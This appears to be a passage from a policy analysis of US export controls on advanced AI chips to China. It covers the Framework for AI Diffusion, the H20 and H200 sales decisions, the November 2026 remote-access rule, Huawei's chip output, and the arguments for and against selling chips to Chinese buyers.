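Recent reports of delays tie them to chip limits less clearly than the headlines suggest. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed its planned release date for its GLM-5.5 model. One source partly blamed American companies' improved defences against distillation. The source only forecast an effect from chip limits, saying that a US rule on remote access to chips, which had taken effect a week earlier, could push the release into 2027. Another developer, Moonshot AI, expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. These forecasts show that the companies depend on foreign chips, but not how well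 they would adapt without them. That same week, Z.AI released a smaller model with a new design that, the company says, matches the performance of models three to four times its size, which is the sort of response Brookings predicted.

Brookings' later *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* is closer to RAND's view than the 2025 article was. It describes Chinese AI companies, particularly startups, as short of computing power because of export controls and limited capital. Chinese state media partly agree. In the Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) quoted the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best models "could persist for quite some time." Xiang expected China to compete on affordable, practical AI instead.

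Huawei's chips could eventually make American limits irrelevant, and DeepSeek's models already run on them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) examined how well V3 and R1 suit one of Huawei's large systems, and Tao reports that a widely used open-source program supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei configurations. But running a finished model is easier than training one. *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题*, a Chinese business column by 巨潮WAVE (2026), found that domestic chips play only a marginal role in training, and the traces in V4 match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei also makes too few chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put its total output of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei shelved plans in September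 2026 to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China.

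## What became of the tighter controls FDD asked for

In a January 2025 brief, FDD asked for two measures aimed at China: the Framework for AI Diffusion and limits on American investment in Chinese technology. The Trump administration dropped the framework within four months. Congress wrote a version of the investment limits into law that December. By then the administration had also agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much better chip than the H20, a step FDD had not anticipated in the brief.

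### The Framework and its withdrawal

Before the Framework, a Chinese company could still use chips that BIS barred from China if they were in a country such as Malaysia. A middleman could smuggle the chips into China, or a Malaysian data centre could legally rent them out over the internet. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing fell outside its regulations.

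The Framework tried to restrict both routes by limiting how many chips such countries could import. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained barred from buying them. Most other countries were each capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, although data centre operators that met American security standards could exceed the cap.

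Caps of that size might have stopped Chinese companies from renting or smuggling hundreds of thousands of chips through a single country. They would not have prevented another V3, because 50,000 chips are enough for 24 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train it.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Framework. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also mentions protests from industry.

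FDD's public comment, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is dated 15 May, so FDD was asking BIS to strengthen a rule that BIS had just abandoned. The comment lists no individual author. In the earlier brief, Burnham had simply asked the administration to finalise the rule, but FDD now wanted BIS to screen foreign buyers by how their governments behave. Countries that vet Chinese investment, match American export controls and protect university research would get priority, while those with a high risk of diversion would face tighter limits.

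Singleton was less enthusiastic about the Framework. Export Compliance Daily's *US-Nvidia Chip Revenue-Sharing Deal Is 'as Clear as Mud,' Former Official Says* (2025) quotes a podcast interview from that August in which he said the Biden administration "maybe in certain cases overthought some of those questions". He added that the pendulum might since have swung too far towards the view that controls don't work. These remarks don't amount to a rejection of the Framework, but he may not have wanted everything his program's brief had asked for.

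The withdrawal may have loosened existing controls as well as cancelling a future one. According to Burnham in FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), the Commerce Department acknowledged in May 2026 that suspending the Framework had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year. This was probably because the Framework had replaced some older licence requirements, which, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored only in November 2026. Burnham did not say how much Chinese firms bought this way.

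### Outbound investment

The Treasury began restricting some American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI on 2 January 2025, four weeks before the brief. But those restrictions rested on an executive order, which any president could revoke. Burnham asked Congress to act, and Burnham and Kershner (2025) repeated the request in July.

Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The act put the restrictions on outbound investment into statute, extended them to other technologies such as hypersonic weapons, and gave the Treasury 450 days to write the regulations. This came closer to what FDD had asked for than anything else the government did.

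### From the H20 to the H200

The administration first tightened the rules on direct sales to China, then loosened them twice. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025), Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the resumption was part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals. In August the administration let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which, as Fortune (2025) put it, turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip".

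Singleton objected to this arrangement. "It monetizes risk," he said in the same podcast interview, comparing it to a toll that shows Beijing that advanced American computing power is available at the right price. He also doubted that anyone had established that the deal was legal. Officials had defended the sales by calling the H20 badly outdated, but Singleton thought this missed the point because the chip still "leapfrogs anything that China can build on its own". These remarks are far more specific than anything he said about chips at the March hearing.

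Matt Pottinger, who chairs FDD's China Program, made the longest public case against the reversal with Liza Tobin of the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington institute. In *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (The Free Press, 2025), they asked Trump to halt all H20 sales and block future chips designed for China. Some of their evidence is weaker than the article's tone suggests. They wrote that H20s were "instrumental" in the DeepSeek model that shocked the world, but DeepSeek reported training V3 and R1 on H800s. They also cited procurement records on Chinese military robots and other weapons, but those records show only that the military tried to buy Nvidia chips, not that it got them.

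Nvidia seems to have sold few H20s in China at first. Semafor's *Beijing warns against buying Nvidia's H20 chips* (2025) reported that China had urged its companies to avoid the chip, citing quality and security. Later that month, Bishop (2025), in *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity*, noted that Nvidia had sold no H20s to Chinese customers in its second quarter and had assumed no such sales in its third-quarter forecast. The forecast is more informative because the ban had covered most of the second quarter.

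Then, in December 2025, Trump approved the sale to China of Nvidia's H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to an estimate in *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China* (Kapoor, 2025). Nvidia could sell it to customers vetted by the Commerce Department, and the government would take 25 percent. "Washington may approve the chips, but Beijing still has to let them in," Singleton told Kapoor. He said Chinese companies wanted the H200, but the Chinese state distrusted American chips and took pride in its own.

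Burnham's view of the H200 changed over the following months. In December, Burnham (2025) wrote in *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* that the deal would probably not have "a fundamental impact on China's computing power" and that China did not even want the chips. He argued that the real damage was Washington giving up its best leverage for fear of a trade dispute. By July 2026, after Beijing had reportedly let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy H200s, he was warning that even limited sales posed a serious risk. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had just told Congress that there had been "very few shipments". Burnham's December judgment fits that account better, because a small number of chips cannot do much to close a national gap in computing power, and his remark that each one "may be used directly by the Chinese military" describes only a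 possibility.

The administration was also reluctant to act against DeepSeek itself. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that in 2025 a committee of government agencies had approved adding the company to the Entity List. American suppliers need a hard-to-get licence to sell to a company on that list. By June 2026 the administration had still not listed DeepSeek because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing. Selling chips like the H200 to any Chinese buyer already required a licence, so a listing would mainly have made licences for sales to DeepSeek harder to get and extended the requirement to less advanced American goods.

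### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed direction in November 2026, in the middle of a scandal. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). BIS released a rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, since the House had already passed a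 bill on remote access and lawyers at Morrison Foerster wrote that the industry had expected some of the changes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that the supplier knows will provide a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, software that picks products or videos for users. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the chips go to an American company and the supplier meets reporting requirements. The rule formally abolishes the Framework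 for AI Diffusion.

The rule counts 12 million units of total processing performance as a large amount. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The threshold equals about 760 H100s or H800s, enough to repeat V3's training run in about five months. It applies to a single data centre or to several networked to work as one, so a Chinese company could also rent smaller amounts from unconnected sites for experiments or for serving customers. Splitting one large training run among those sites would be much harder. The rule will therefore restrict the largest Chinese models more than models of V3's size.

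The rule goes further on cloud computing than Burnham wanted in January 2025, but less far on third countries. The Framework mainly capped imports, while the new rule focuses on who uses the chips. The new rule singles out five countries and sets no national caps, whereas the Framework had capped most of the world. In targeting particular countries, it is closer to the public comment of May 2025 in which FDD asked for tighter limits on countries with a high risk of diversion. BIS will review applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, so a lenient administration could approve many of them.

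The November rule also does not appear to reach purchases within the United States, because it covers exports and transfers abroad. Burnham had described this gap in March, after an indictment accused three people connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to ship $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese customers. In FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), he wrote that Chinese firms operating inside the United States could still buy advanced chips freely. He wanted Congress to limit their access wherever the chips were, and to give BIS more resources.

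Singleton does not seem to have commented publicly on the rule. In April, FDD Action (2026), FDD's advocacy affiliate, had quoted him as saying that "compute is power" and that advanced chips and cloud infrastructure were strategic assets, which suggests that he would welcome the rule. Six days before BIS released it, he published an article on the Huang affair. The subtitle, listed on FDD's *Nvidia* page, was a call for Democrats and Republicans to work together to keep China from winning the AI race.

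### The case for selling chips to China

Nvidia and the administration had reasons for the sales beyond revenue, including keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Pottinger and Tobin quoted Lutnick as wanting to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters (2025) that America wins when the world builds on its technology. Much of this dependence comes from CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, because a company that has written code for CUDA must adapt it before switching to Huawei.

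They also argued that bans speed up Chinese chipmaking by guaranteeing Huawei customers. *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism* (Pan, 2025) reported that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, defended the H20 sales on this ground. After the Huang scandal, Castro (2026) warned in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that sweeping new restrictions would weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and preferred targeted enforcement. A person familiar with the H200 decision told Bloomberg Government that Trump saw less risk in selling the chip because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance (*Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains*, 2025). A single Huawei system may perform comparably, but Huawei makes far too few of them to meet Chinese demand.

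Pottinger and Tobin replied that Beijing has pursued self-reliance since 1949 and will continue to, whatever Nvidia sells. They cited Nortel and Lucent, Western telecom companies that bet heavily on the Chinese market and lost it to Huawei. They added that Nvidia could not meet global demand, so making chips for China might leave fewer for Americans. Singleton (2025) responded to the point about CUDA in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, arguing that selling China chips with full software support would train its engineers and speed up the move to domestic chips, after which Beijing could cut off the American ones whenever it liked.

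The reply works well against the hope of keeping China dependent, since a government that tells its companies to avoid the H20 is plainly trying not to depend on it. It works less well against the claim that bans speed up Chinese chipmaking, because Beijing could have wanted self-reliance since 1949 and still have pursued it harder after 2022. In *Back to the Future*, Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, said that keeping China dependent did not fit Beijing's plans, but also that the Biden-era controls had "turbocharged" the drive for self-reliance. Singleton's argument about training also has a weakness, because engineers who learn CUDA get used to it, which Nvidia is counting on.

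Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In one, Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
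|---|---|---|---|
| Rent through US cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce tight controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Tight controls look better in every column. But Nvidia argues that the controls themselves would make Chinese chipmaking grow. If Nvidia is entirely right, the fair comparison for 2030 is between renting with weak Chinese chipmaking and tight controls with strong Chinese chipmaking, and the gap is fivefold in both cases. The controls would still have given the United States a wider lead in 2027, but by 2030 China would be making much more of its computing power itself, and Washington could no longer take that away.
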